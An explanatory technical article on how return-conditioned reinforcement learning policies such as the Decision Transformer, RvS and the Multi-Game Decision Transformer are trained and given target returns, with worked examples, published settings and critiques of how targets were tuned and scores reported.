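# Choosing the target return for a return-conditioned policy, and what happens when it lies outside the training data

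## How a policy is trained and run on a requested return

A return-conditioned policy is a program that chooses actions based on the current situation and, unusually, the total reward its user wants it to collect. Such policies belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward, but researchers train them by supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict recorded answers from recorded inputs. This makes training simple and stable, but it also means that someone has to specify the desired total reward every time the policy runs, and the policy's behaviour depends on that number.

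Some vocabulary first. At each step a policy observes a state (the joint angles of a simulated robot, say, or the last few frames of a video game), picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of it. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the part of that sum from $t$ onwards,

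$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T,$$

so at the first step the two coincide. Conventional reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, often by way of a value function, a learned estimate of the return that will follow from a state or an action. In the offline version of the problem the learner cannot try anything out. It has only an offline dataset, a fixed set of trajectories, and whatever produced them (a half-trained agent, a mixture of agents, a person) goes by the name of the behaviour policy, written $\beta$.

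### Hindsight labelling

Most recorded play is mediocre, and a model that imitates all of it (behaviour cloning) ends up mediocre too. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) avoids this by treating a poor trajectory as a good demonstration of how to obtain a poor return. After an episode ends, hindsight labelling attaches to each state and action the return-to-go that actually followed. The model then learns to predict the action from the state and the return-to-go, so nobody has to mark which actions were good. When the policy runs, the user enters a high return-to-go, and the model should produce the kind of action that accompanied high values in the data.

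In the same month Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed nearly the same thing, and a companion paper by Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a working algorithm. The method is "upside-down" because it takes a return as input and outputs an action, whereas an ordinary action-value function takes an action and predicts a return. Its "commands" have two parts, a desired return and a desired horizon (the number of steps in which to collect it). Because of the horizon, any stretch of a trajectory can serve as a training example. Schmidhuber counts roughly half a million in a single trial of 1,000 steps, one for each pair of start and end times. Srivastava and colleagues trained only on stretches that run to the end of the episode, because they cared about the total return. Without the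 horizon, the method reduces to the scheme of Kumar and colleagues; *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that removing the return as well leaves behaviour cloning.

Both of the 2019 algorithms alternated between training the model and collecting new episodes. Requesting too high a return therefore did little harm, because the algorithm labelled the resulting episode with the return it actually earned and trained the model on it. A policy trained offline gets no such correction, which is a large part of why the choice of target return matters more in that setting.

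### The Decision Transformer and RvS

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the idea offline and gave it to a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Theirs is also the paper that popularised return conditioning, in the account of *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). A trajectory becomes a sequence

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T$$

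in which a learned layer turns each element into one token, a vector of fixed length, and adds a second vector that encodes the timestep. The model receives the last $K$ steps, so $3K$ tokens, and a causal mask hides from each position everything that comes after it. At the position of $s_t$ the model outputs its prediction of $a_t$. It has access by then to the return-to-go, the state and the earlier steps, but not to the answer. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is the cross-entropy

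$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t}\right),$$

with $\theta$ the network's weights and the sum running over the $K$ steps in view; for continuous actions, such as motor torques, it is the squared error between predicted and recorded action. Nothing in either loss asks for a high return. Chen and colleagues also tried having the model predict states and returns, found no improvement, and left both out.

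Removing the history by setting $K=1$ lowered the score on the Atari game Breakout from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100. *Decision Transformer* hypothesizes that the data mixes many policies and that the history lets the transformer identify which one produced the actions. If so, the history also carries information about how good the play should be, in addition to the requested return.

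Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, removed both the history and the transformer. (The title stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning.) Their model is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its input is the current state with one number appended. The number is an average future reward,

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H-t+1}\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

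where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, whatever the length $T$ of the one at hand. This looks like a technicality, but Emmons and colleagues found it important, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and a simulated one-legged hopper earns 3 points per step until it falls over at step 200. Dividing by the actual length gives it a label of 3 at the start, exactly what a hopper that stayed up for the whole episode would get. Dividing by $H$ gives 0.6.

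It is unclear how much the architecture contributes. Emmons and colleagues report average scores over twelve locomotion datasets of 54.7 for RvS, 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 39.6 for behaviour cloning, on a scale where 100 is an expert policy. A much cruder method, which clones only the tenth of the trajectories with the highest returns, scored 56.2, so conditioning on a high return did about as well as this filtering on these datasets.

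The results were different on Atari, where Chen and colleagues worked with far less data. Cloning only the top tenth of the data scored 28.5 on Breakout, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. The latter figure is noisy, with a spread of 97.5 over three seeds, but the gap is much larger than the noise. The low-return trajectories seem to contain useful information about the game, even for a policy that will only be asked for high returns. This is probably the best argument for conditioning on return rather than filtering out low-return data.

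The early papers also found that a network can ignore the requested return. The loss penalises this only to the extent that the return helps predict the recorded action. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they appended the command to the state, and Kumar and colleagues got substantially better results when they multiplied an embedding of the target into the hidden layers. RvS does well with plain appending, which the paper attributes to careful tuning of the network's capacity.

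### The test-time loop

Running a Decision Transformer takes four steps:

1. Choose a target return $g_1$ for the episode and observe the starting state.
2. Give the model the current target $g_t$ and the state, along with the recent history, and carry out the action it outputs.
3. Observe the reward $r_t$ and the next state.
4. Set $g_{t+1} = g_t - r_t$ and go back to step 2, until the episode ends.

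If the user asks for 90 points and the first action earns 7, the target return for the second step is 83. Subtracting the reward keeps the target consistent with the training labels, which satisfy $\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$ in any recorded trajectory. The target after the first step is therefore the return still to be earned, although it can become unusual for that point in the episode when play goes badly. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses the same loop and also reduces the horizon by one at each step.

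Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the run-time policy as $\pi_f(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s, f(s))$, where the conditioning function $f$ assigns a target to every state. The loop above is the case in which $f$ starts at a constant and falls by the reward received. A method that predicts or samples a fresh target at every step uses a different $f$ with the same trained model.

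The same trained policy can be run with a low or high target return by changing only the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) states that the model should ideally represent "a family of policies indexed by the target". Something like this happens in practice. Srivastava and colleagues tested an agent trained on LunarLander, a small spacecraft-landing game, with a range of initial target returns, averaging 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, even though most of the later training had used episodes with returns near the maximum. Some of their other agents did not produce very low returns when these were requested.

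### What an ideal model learns

Suppose the dataset is unlimited and the model flexible enough to fit it perfectly. The loss is then smallest when the model reproduces the conditional distribution of actions in the data, and by Bayes' rule Brandfonbrener and colleagues write this as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ is proportional to $\beta(a \mid s)\, P_\beta(g \mid s,a)$. The policy's probability of choosing an action is how often the behaviour policy chose it in this state, multiplied by how often a return of exactly $g$ followed when it did, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For a Decision Transformer, $s$ stands for the whole visible history. When returns are continuous, probability densities replace the probabilities, as in the derivation in *A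 Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Under this formula, an action that the behaviour policy never took in a state keeps probability zero, whatever return is requested. The term $P_\beta(g \mid s,a)$ describes the returns the behaviour policy got by continuing after $a$, which may be much lower than those a good policy could have got after the same action.

With few states, training and running the policy reduces to counting. For example, a dataset might contain three trajectories from a two-step game. The player first goes left or right. The left room allows only one move, while the right room allows up or down.

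| Trajectory | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go | RvS label ($H=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | left room | wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | start | right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | right room | up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | start | right | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | right room | down | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the start $\beta$ goes left a third of the time and right two thirds.

Suppose the requested return is 5. Left never led to 5 in the training data, so its weight is $\tfrac13 \times 0 = 0$. Right led to 5 in one case out of two, so its weight is $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$, which rescales to 1, and the policy always goes right. It earns a reward of 1, which lowers the target to 4. In the right-hand room, only down ever preceded a return-to-go of 4, so the policy goes down and the episode returns 5.

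When the requested return is 2, left gets weight $\tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac13$ because it always led to 2, and right gets $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$ again. The policy therefore chooses each with probability $\tfrac12$, although the behaviour policy chose right twice as often as left. If it goes left, it earns 2 immediately. If it goes right, it earns 1, the target becomes 1, and it goes up, where the run with the higher target went down. The return is 2 either way. Behaviour cloning on the same data would average 3, the mean of the three recorded returns.

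A request for 3 matches no trajectory, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Srivastava and colleagues give an example with three trajectories that shows what the horizon adds. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a step with a reward of −1, while the other gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both routes return 1 in total, so a requested return of 1 alone doesn't determine which action to take. If the request is for a return of 1 in two steps, the first action is correct, and if it is for 1 in one step, the second is.

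The ideal policy achieves exactly the requested return in the two-step game because the game is deterministic. In a deterministic environment, if some trajectory from $s$ began with $a$ and returned $g$, then taking $a$ again brings the same reward $r$ and the same next state, from which a return of $g - r$ is possible under the behaviour policy. The same argument applies at each later step until the episode ends with a remaining target of zero. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the ideal policy achieves the requested return if the dynamics are deterministic (the starting state may still be random), the target falls by the reward received, and the requested return has positive probability under $\beta$. If the request equals the best return achievable from the starting state, the ideal policy is optimal.

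This guarantee holds only if all of its conditions are met, including that the user already knows which return to request.

### Locomotion and Atari as test beds

Most of the evidence on how trained models respond to their targets comes from two families of data. *D4RL* (2020) is a benchmark of offline datasets, and its locomotion part has three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each body, Chen and colleagues used three datasets. "Medium" holds a million steps from a policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. "Medium-replay" holds everything that an agent recorded while it trained up to that level. "Medium-expert" joins a million medium steps to a million expert ones. Scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for the expert:

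$$100 \cdot \frac{\text{return} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}.$$

Whether a requested return is ordinary or extreme depends on the dataset. For example, an expert-level return is ordinary in the medium-expert dataset but far above the typical trajectory's return in the medium dataset.

The Atari data comes from *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trained several DQN agents (DQN is a value-based method) on each of 60 games for 200 million frames and saved their gameplay. The data includes an agent's clumsy first episodes as well as its best ones. Chen and colleagues used 1% of it, 500,000 steps out of 50 million, on four games: Breakout, Qbert, Pong and Seaquest.

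Both families suit return conditioning, which in theory requires nearly deterministic environments. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that offline methods had mostly been tested on deterministic locomotion tasks and "near-deterministic" Atari games. The Atari games had some randomness because the DQN agents played with sticky actions. At each step, there was a 25% probability that the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one.

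*Minari* (2026), a public library of 338 offline datasets, includes 31 from D4RL and 57 for Atari. Its Atari data comes from PPO rather than DQN, so scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the DQN replay dataset.

Training fits the policy's response to every return in the data but gives no rule for choosing among them, and the loop starts from whatever target it is given, so the user has to choose $g$. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum, which no trajectory in any dataset can have reached. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task. They left for future work the problem of choosing it in a truly offline setting, where nobody can test candidates by running them.

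## Setting the target return by hand

The simplest way to run a return-conditioned policy is to pick one number in advance and request it at the start of every episode. Deployers usually begin from one of two reference points: the dataset maximum $G_{\max}$, which is the highest return of any trajectory in the offline dataset, or the expert return $G^*$, which is the return of a strong reference policy or a skilled human player and may be far higher. The common rules are these:

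| Rule | Initial target | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert return | $g_1 = G^*$ | a score from someone or something already good at the task |
| Dataset maximum | $g_1 = G_{\max}$ | the dataset |
| Multiple | $g_1 = c\,G^*$ or $g_1 = c\,G_{\max}$, with $c > 1$ | the reference value and a choice of $c$ |
| Trial runs | $g_1 = \arg\max_{g \in C} \bar J(g)$ | access to the environment |

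In the last row, $C$ is a list of candidate targets and $\bar J(g)$ is the policy's average return over some test episodes with target $g$.

An expert return is easy to find for a benchmark, because other people have already trained experts on it, but a new problem may not have one. The highest return in the dataset is always available, although it can come from a single lucky trajectory.

Multiplying the highest return in the training data relies on the policy to extrapolate. High target returns went with good actions in training, so a still higher target might produce better ones. But the result of multiplying depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. If the best recorded game ended at −4, five times that is −20, which is almost the worst possible score. If it ended at 20, five times that is 100, which no game can reach.

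### The Decision Transformer's targets

Chen and colleagues used multiples of the dataset maximum for Atari and the expert return for simulated locomotion. Their appendix lists the following targets (Reacher is a small goal-reaching task):

| Task | Target return | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | about 1 × dataset maximum |
| Qbert | 2,500 | about 5 × dataset maximum |
| Pong | 20 | about 1 × dataset maximum |
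| Seaquest | 1,450 | about 5 × dataset maximum |
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | half the expert return |
| Hopper | 3,600 | expert return |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | expert return |
| Reacher | 50 | expert return |

For the Atari games, they searched over targets of one, three and five times the maximum return in the dataset. For locomotion, they didn't search, and they used one target per body across all of its datasets. They halved the HalfCheetah target because the returns in its datasets are lower, relative to an expert's, than those for the other bodies, so even the expert-return rule required looking at the data.

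The target returns for Qbert and Seaquest are probably on a different scale from the reported scores. If the Qbert target of 2,500 is five times the maximum return in the data, that maximum was about 500, and the same calculation gives 290 for Seaquest. Yet behaviour cloning on the same data averaged 2,464 points on Qbert and 969 on Seaquest, and a cloned policy should not average three to five times the best trajectory it learned from. DQN agents commonly learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, while the reported scores count full game points, which would explain the gap. If so, the 2,500 requested and the 2,216 achieved on Qbert are close only by coincidence, and the request was far above any return in the training labels. In a separate experiment on history length, Chen and colleagues raised the Qbert target to 14,000 and reported no significant effect.

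The 2026 paper *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* explains the habit of setting the initial target above the theoretical maximum return as a way to prompt the transformer towards higher-reward trajectories. Not all published targets are that high. Chen and colleagues asked for 20 in Pong, just under the maximum, and for no more than an expert's return in locomotion. The 2026 paper also warns that a target can be too high or too low, so a user who starts above the maximum still has to find out how far above it to go.

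### Tuning the target for each dataset

Emmons and colleagues chose the locomotion targets below, shown in normalised D4RL scores alongside the scores that the tuned policies achieved. The "random" datasets contain trajectories from a random policy.

| Dataset | Target | Achieved score |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 110 | 92.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110 | 101.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110 | 106.0 |
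| Walker2d medium | 90 | 71.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 90 | 73.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 90 | 60.6 |
| Hopper medium | 60 | 60.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 40 | 38.0 |
| Random, all three bodies | 40 | −0.2 to 7.7 |

The targets broadly follow the quality of the data, but nobody could have worked them out from the data alone. The target for the medium dataset was 60 on Hopper and 90 on Walker2d. On Walker2d medium-expert, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. Emmons and colleagues remark that this is not obvious in advance.

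They also looked for a way to tune their networks without running them. Using recordings of a simulated robot kitchen, they trained on 80% of the data and compared the prediction error on the rest with the returns that the policies achieved. The correlation varied too much between datasets for the error to be a reliable guide. In a further comparison, settings with nearly identical error differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4. Held-out error cannot help the user choose a target even in principle, because it measures how well the network predicts actions at the returns in the recordings and does not change with the return the user later requests.

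### The objection to trial runs

Tuning the target return by trial requires running episodes in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Offline learning is usually motivated by industrial control and robotics, where interaction is expensive or unsafe. An operator who can't run a half-trained policy on a factory line for these reasons also can't test several target returns there.

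Sweeping over target returns can take many episodes. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) evaluated its Decision Transformer baseline at eleven scalings of the target, from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, with 100 episodes per evaluation. That makes 1,100 episodes, not counting repeats over random seeds. On a task with episodes of 1,000 steps, the sweep takes 1.1 million steps, more than a D4RL medium dataset contains. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) raised its score on Hopper medium from 67 to 97.5 by training further with 200,000 new steps. The steps needed for a full sweep could instead be used to improve the policy.

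In a simulator, though, a few evaluation runs may take little time or compute. Testing five candidate targets for ten episodes each takes at most 50,000 steps on these tasks, the network needs no retraining, and a bad target doesn't damage anything. A user in that position should probably run the search. So should someone who can supervise a handful of runs on a real machine, as long as a poor run does no lasting damage.

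Even if trying each target takes little compute, a published score for the best of several targets isn't directly comparable with a score for behaviour cloning. It measures both the policy and the search, and behaviour cloning has no target to search over, so the search can only favour the return-conditioned policy. Choosing the target with the highest score also tends to overstate its performance. If eleven targets are equally good and the test episodes measure each with an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high on average. Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this bias, because it is upwards on every dataset, but testing the chosen target on new episodes does.

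Chen and colleagues searched over twelve combinations of three multiples and four history lengths for each Atari game, and their Qbert score has a mean of 2,216 and a spread of 1,524. With that much noise, selecting among the combinations could affect the reported score a good deal. For locomotion, the average scores of RvS and the Decision Transformer come from targets chosen in different ways, with one set tuned for each dataset and the other fixed for each body. The 2.3-point gap between them is therefore weak evidence about the two architectures.

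### Learners that collect new data

If a learner can gather new episodes, its target also influences what it will learn from next. A request that only reproduces old behaviour adds little to the training data, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that poorly chosen requests can slow learning or stall it. Their version of upside-down reinforcement learning therefore raises the request as the agent's record improves. It keeps a buffer of the best episodes so far and takes from it the $k$ episodes with the highest returns. With $M$ and $S$ for the mean and standard deviation of those returns, and $\bar L$ for the mean length of the episodes, the commands for exploration are

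$$g_1 \sim \mathcal{U}[M,\, M+S], \qquad h_1 = \bar L,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution and $h_1$ is the initial horizon. When better episodes enter the buffer, $M$ rises and the requests rise with it. For evaluation the target is $g_1 = M$, the bottom of the range, on the assumption that the agent can repeat returns like those it has already obtained. Srivastava and colleagues note that this assumption fails in environments where chance plays a large part.

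The best value of $k$ varied widely. A random search chose 100 for LunarLander and 1 for Swimmer, a three-link robot in a viscous fluid. With a single episode the standard deviation is zero, so the range shrinks to one point and the target for Swimmer is always the best return so far. Any improvement then has to come from randomness in the agent's actions. The agent nevertheless outperformed two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, on this task, so a target above past returns can't have been essential there. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) still takes its commands from the $k$ best episodes in memory, though its policy can be a random forest instead of a neural network.

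Kumar and colleagues derive their rule from an optimisation problem. They maximise the expected return under a limit on how far the distribution of trajectories and returns may move from the one in the data. The solution leaves the behaviour at each given return unchanged and reweights the returns themselves:

$$p_{\text{new}}(g) \propto p_{\text{data}}(g)\, e^{g/\eta}.$$

The constant $\eta > 0$ comes from the limit, and a smaller $\eta$ means a larger shift. If the returns in the data are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, completing the square shows that the new distribution is also normal, with mean $m + s^2/\eta$ and the same variance. The target therefore hardly moves when the returns vary little. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and $\eta = 40$, the mean target rises to 110.

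The working algorithm is cruder. It keeps a normal distribution over targets and updates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ using the soft maximum, $\log \sum_i e^{g_i}$, of the values in the data. For $n$ values this lies between the largest one and the largest plus $\log n$. The rules for exploration and evaluation are then

$$g_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad g_1^{\text{eval}} = \mu + \sigma.$$

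Kumar and colleagues evaluate their policy with a target return one standard deviation above the centre of their exploration targets, while Srivastava and colleagues use the bottom of their exploration range. Neither paper compares the two choices. Kumar and colleagues admit that finding better trajectories depends on generalisation and chance, and that the policy might not generalise to higher target returns.

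The Online Decision Transformer first trains offline and then continues with new episodes. Zheng and colleagues give it separate targets for exploration and evaluation:

$$g_{\text{online}} = 2G^*, \qquad g_{\text{eval}} = G^*.$$

On Hopper, for example, the target return is 7,200 during exploration and 3,600 during testing. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, the exploration target is 2, which is impossible to achieve. The formula doesn't hold for HalfCheetah, where the paper uses 12,000 for exploration and 6,000 for testing. According to Chen and colleagues, 6,000 is only half an expert's return, so the exploration target is about expert level.

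Zheng and colleagues chose a large fixed target because raising it further no longer changed the pretrained model's return. They argue that this makes the method usable when the expert return is unknown, since a generous guess is enough. The factor of 2 seems to matter little. On the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, it gave final scores 1.8 to 5.1 points higher than $g_{\text{online}} = G^*$ did, a difference similar in size to the spread between training runs.

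The target in this method never rises during training. The learner improves through hindsight labelling of its new episodes, and without that it soon stops improving. Zheng and colleagues did try a rising target,

$$g_{\text{online}} = Q_q(\text{returns in the buffer}),$$

where $Q_q$ is the $q$-th percentile, so that the request goes up as the buffer fills with better episodes. The fixed target beat every version of this, and among the percentiles the higher ones did better.

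*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) tested another schedule, on simulated robot-hand tasks where the Online Decision Transformer had struggled after pretraining on poor data:

$$g_{\text{online}}(N) = g_{\text{eval}} - 0.99^{N}\left(g_{\text{eval}} - \bar G_{\text{data}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of new episodes so far and $\bar G_{\text{data}}$ is the average return in the offline dataset. The requested return starts at that average and moves halfway to the evaluation target after about 69 episodes, and nine tenths of the way after about 230. This schedule did not work, and the paper's explanation is that the tasks are too hard for random exploration to find improvements, however slowly the target rises. In a related test, an expert policy played the opening steps of each episode before the learner took over. The learner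 still failed at hammering a nail, but it solved that task once the training included gradients from a learned value function.

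## Sampling an expert return at every step in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

Setting a target return by hand is manageable for four Atari games. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer to play 41 games, which makes setting targets by hand awkward, mainly because the games' returns have no common scale. Clipping every reward to −1, 0 or 1 doesn't solve this. In the clipped data, episode returns range from 0 to about 6 in Gravitar and from 0 to about 800 in Krull, so a target of 40 would be impossible in Gravitar and a poor result in Krull.

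Knowing what a good player scores doesn't help much either, because clipped returns are in different units from game scores. The trained model averages 291 game points in Breakout, although the clipped returns in its training data only go up to about 100. The remaining option is to test candidate targets in trial runs. Testing eleven targets for 16 episodes each in all 41 games would take 7,216 episodes, and the search would have to be repeated after every retraining.

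Lee and colleagues did not want to rely on the user to set a target return, so they used a method called expert-return sampling. Their model predicts how likely each return is from the current situation. At every step, a formula shifts this distribution towards high returns, and the program draws the target from the shifted distribution.

### Moving the return after the observation

The original Decision Transformer puts the return-to-go before the state, so a prediction of the return at that position could not take the current state into account. Lee and colleagues therefore change the order:

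$$\dots,\; o_t^1, \dots, o_t^{36},\; \hat R_t,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; \dots$$

Here $o_t^1$ to $o_t^{36}$ are square patches of the current video frame. After the last patch, the model outputs a probability for each possible return-to-go. After the return token, it outputs a probability for each of 18 joystick actions. The input covers four frames at a time, or 4 × 39 = 156 tokens. No token identifies the game, so the model has to infer it from the images.

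Training is still next-token prediction with hindsight labels, but the loss now covers returns and rewards as well as actions. Unlike the original Decision Transformer, the model uses its return prediction at run time to set the target return.

A return token takes one of 121 values, the whole numbers from −20 to 100, and the scale is the same in every game. Lee and colleagues say this range covers most of the returns in the data. It is narrow for complete episodes, since the axes of their return histograms extend past 100 in 22 of the 41 games. Returns above 100 presumably count as 100. If so, an average episode and an excellent one in a game like Krull can have the same return token for much of their length.

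### Reweighting the prediction

Let $h$ stand for everything the model can see, including the current frame, and $P(R \mid h)$ for its prediction of the return-to-go. Most of the data comes from DQN agents that were still learning, so a target drawn straight from this prediction would usually be mediocre. Lee and colleagues want the returns that would follow if the play were expert, and Bayes' rule gives

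$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, h) \propto P(\text{expert} \mid R, h)\, P(R \mid h).$$

The idea comes from text generation, where a classifier (a model that judges whether a text has some property) can steer a language model towards text with that property. In the Atari version nobody trains a classifier. Lee and colleagues simply assume that

$$P(\text{expert} \mid R, h) \propto \exp\left(\kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right), \qquad \kappa = 10,$$

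with $R_{\text{low}} = -20$ and $R_{\text{high}} = 100$. So the "expert classifier" is a fixed exponential, identical in every state of every game. It contains no information about what experts do in any of them.

The loop at run time is then:

1. Compute $\log P(R \mid h)$ for all 121 returns.
2. Add $\kappa (R - R_{\text{low}})/(R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})$ to each.
3. Rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and sample a target $R_t$.
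4. Enter $R_t$ as the return token, and sample an action from $P(a \mid R_t, h)$.
5. Carry out the action, observe the reward and the next frame, and return to step 1.

The deployer sets no initial target, and the loop does not subtract rewards from one.

The range spans 120 points and $\kappa$ is 10, so the weight grows by a factor of $e$ every 12 points and doubles about every 8.3. Suppose the model expects a return of 20 with probability 0.70, 40 with probability 0.29 and 90 with probability 0.01:

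| Return | Predicted probability | Weight, $e^{(R+20)/12}$ | Product | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 28.0 | 19.6 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 148 | 43.0 | 0.27 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 9,573 | 95.7 | 0.60 |

The model assigns a return of 90 a probability of only 1%, yet 90 becomes the most likely request. If the model predicts 20 with near certainty, a probability of 0.3% on 90 is enough to make the two requests equally likely.

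That would be fine if the model's small probabilities were accurate, but the training loss does little to correct them. A model that spreads 1% of its probability over impossible returns raises its loss on the return token by only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. The reweighting relies most heavily on these small probabilities, even though training constrains them least. A network shared between 41 games may also plausibly give a return of 90 a little probability in games where it is impossible, because it is common in others.

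The formula is the exponential tilt that Kumar and colleagues derived for a whole dataset, with $\eta = 12$, applied here to the prediction at each step separately. If the prediction is roughly normal and well inside the range, the tilt raises the average target by 3 points when the standard deviation is 6, and by 33 when it is 20.

The effect on the actions also has a simple form. For an ideal model without any further cuts, summing over the possible targets gives

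$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \sum_R e^{R/12}\, P(R \mid h)\, P(a \mid R, h) = \beta(a \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[e^{R/12} \mid h, a\right],$$

where the second step uses $P(R \mid h)\,P(a \mid R,h) = \beta(a \mid h)\,P(R \mid h,a)$. The policy imitates the behaviour policy but favours actions whose exponentiated return was high on average. With $\kappa = 0$ the extra factor disappears and the result is behaviour cloning, so $\kappa$ controls how far the policy departs from imitation.

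Using one $\kappa$ and one range for all games makes the tilt toward high returns stronger in some games than in others. In Breakout, where the clipped returns cover roughly 0 to 100, the best return gets about 4,200 times the weight of the worst. In Gravitar, a very good return of 6 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a return of 0, but a mistaken prediction of 90 would get 1,800 times that weight.

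### The percentile cut and the highest of 128 samples

Lee and colleagues sample both returns and actions from only "the top 85th percentile logits" (a logit is the network's raw score for an option). For the actions, they cite nucleus sampling as the inspiration. Nucleus sampling, another technique from text generation, ranks the options by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, here presumably 85%.

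In the example, 90 and 40 together account for 0.88 of the reweighted probability, so the cut removes 20 and the probability of requesting 90 rises from 0.60 to 0.69. Cutting before the reweighting would remove 90 instead, because 20 and 40 account for 0.99 of the original prediction, and the most likely request would be 40. The order therefore determines whether an unlikely high return survives, but the published pseudocode omits the cut and the text doesn't specify where it belongs. The phrase could also mean keeping the 15% of values with the highest logits, or about 18 of the 121 returns.

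The paper also describes a variant that needs no $\kappa$. The program flattens the model's return prediction by raising each probability to the power 0.75 and rescaling, then draws 128 returns from it and uses the highest as the target. It samples actions only from the top half of the logits. In the example, flattening raises the probability of 90 from 0.01 to 0.027, which gives a 97% chance that at least one of 128 draws is 90. This variant targets a rare return even more often than the exponential does. Half the time, the highest of 128 draws lies above the 99.5th percentile of the flattened prediction, so this procedure is a noisy way to find a very high quantile, which other methods train a network to predict directly.

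Lee and colleagues report that the variant worked "similarly well" but give no figures. If it did, the average score over many games may not depend much on exactly how high the targets are.

Google Research's plain-language account from 2022, *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, describes the approach under the heading "Don't Optimize for Return, Just Ask for Optimality". The approach avoids a search for each game, but someone still has to choose $\kappa$, the return range and the cuts. Lee and colleagues picked the 85% cut on actions because it gave the best performance, which they had to measure by running the policy in the games.

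### The 2022 results

The main model had 200 million parameters and trained on 4.1 billion recorded steps, 100 million per game. It scored 126%, compared with 101% for the play in the training data. Both figures are interquartile mean human-normalised scores, which average the middle half of the scores, with a human player at 100%.

The two figures are not fully comparable, because the DQN agents had played with sticky actions, which Lee and colleagues switched off when evaluating the transformer to reduce the variation between episodes. The transformer therefore played a somewhat easier version of the games. They also compared the transformer's three best episodes in each game with the best episode in the training data and found clear improvements in a number of games.

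The comparison with behaviour cloning is fairer, because both policies used the same architecture and played under the same conditions. For behaviour cloning, Lee and colleagues trained a second transformer without return tokens, and the return-conditioned model beat it in 31 of 41 games. Some of the differences were large, with the return-conditioned model scoring 5,174 against 1,176 on Seaquest and 14,706 against 5,163 on Asterix. Behaviour cloning did better on Carnival, by 2,987 to 2,214, and on Bank Heist, by 63 to 5.

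These numbers all come from one training seed, because one run of the 200M model took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller 40M model with five seeds, and the interquartile means averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the large model varies about as much, random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain its 25-point lead over the data.

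Lee and colleagues also tested whether the poor trajectories were useful by retraining the 40M models on only the tenth of trajectories with the highest returns in each game. Behaviour cloning improved, but the return-conditioned model did worse than when trained on all the data. The return-conditioned model trained on all the data also beat behaviour cloning trained on the filtered data. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found on Atari with a much smaller dataset.

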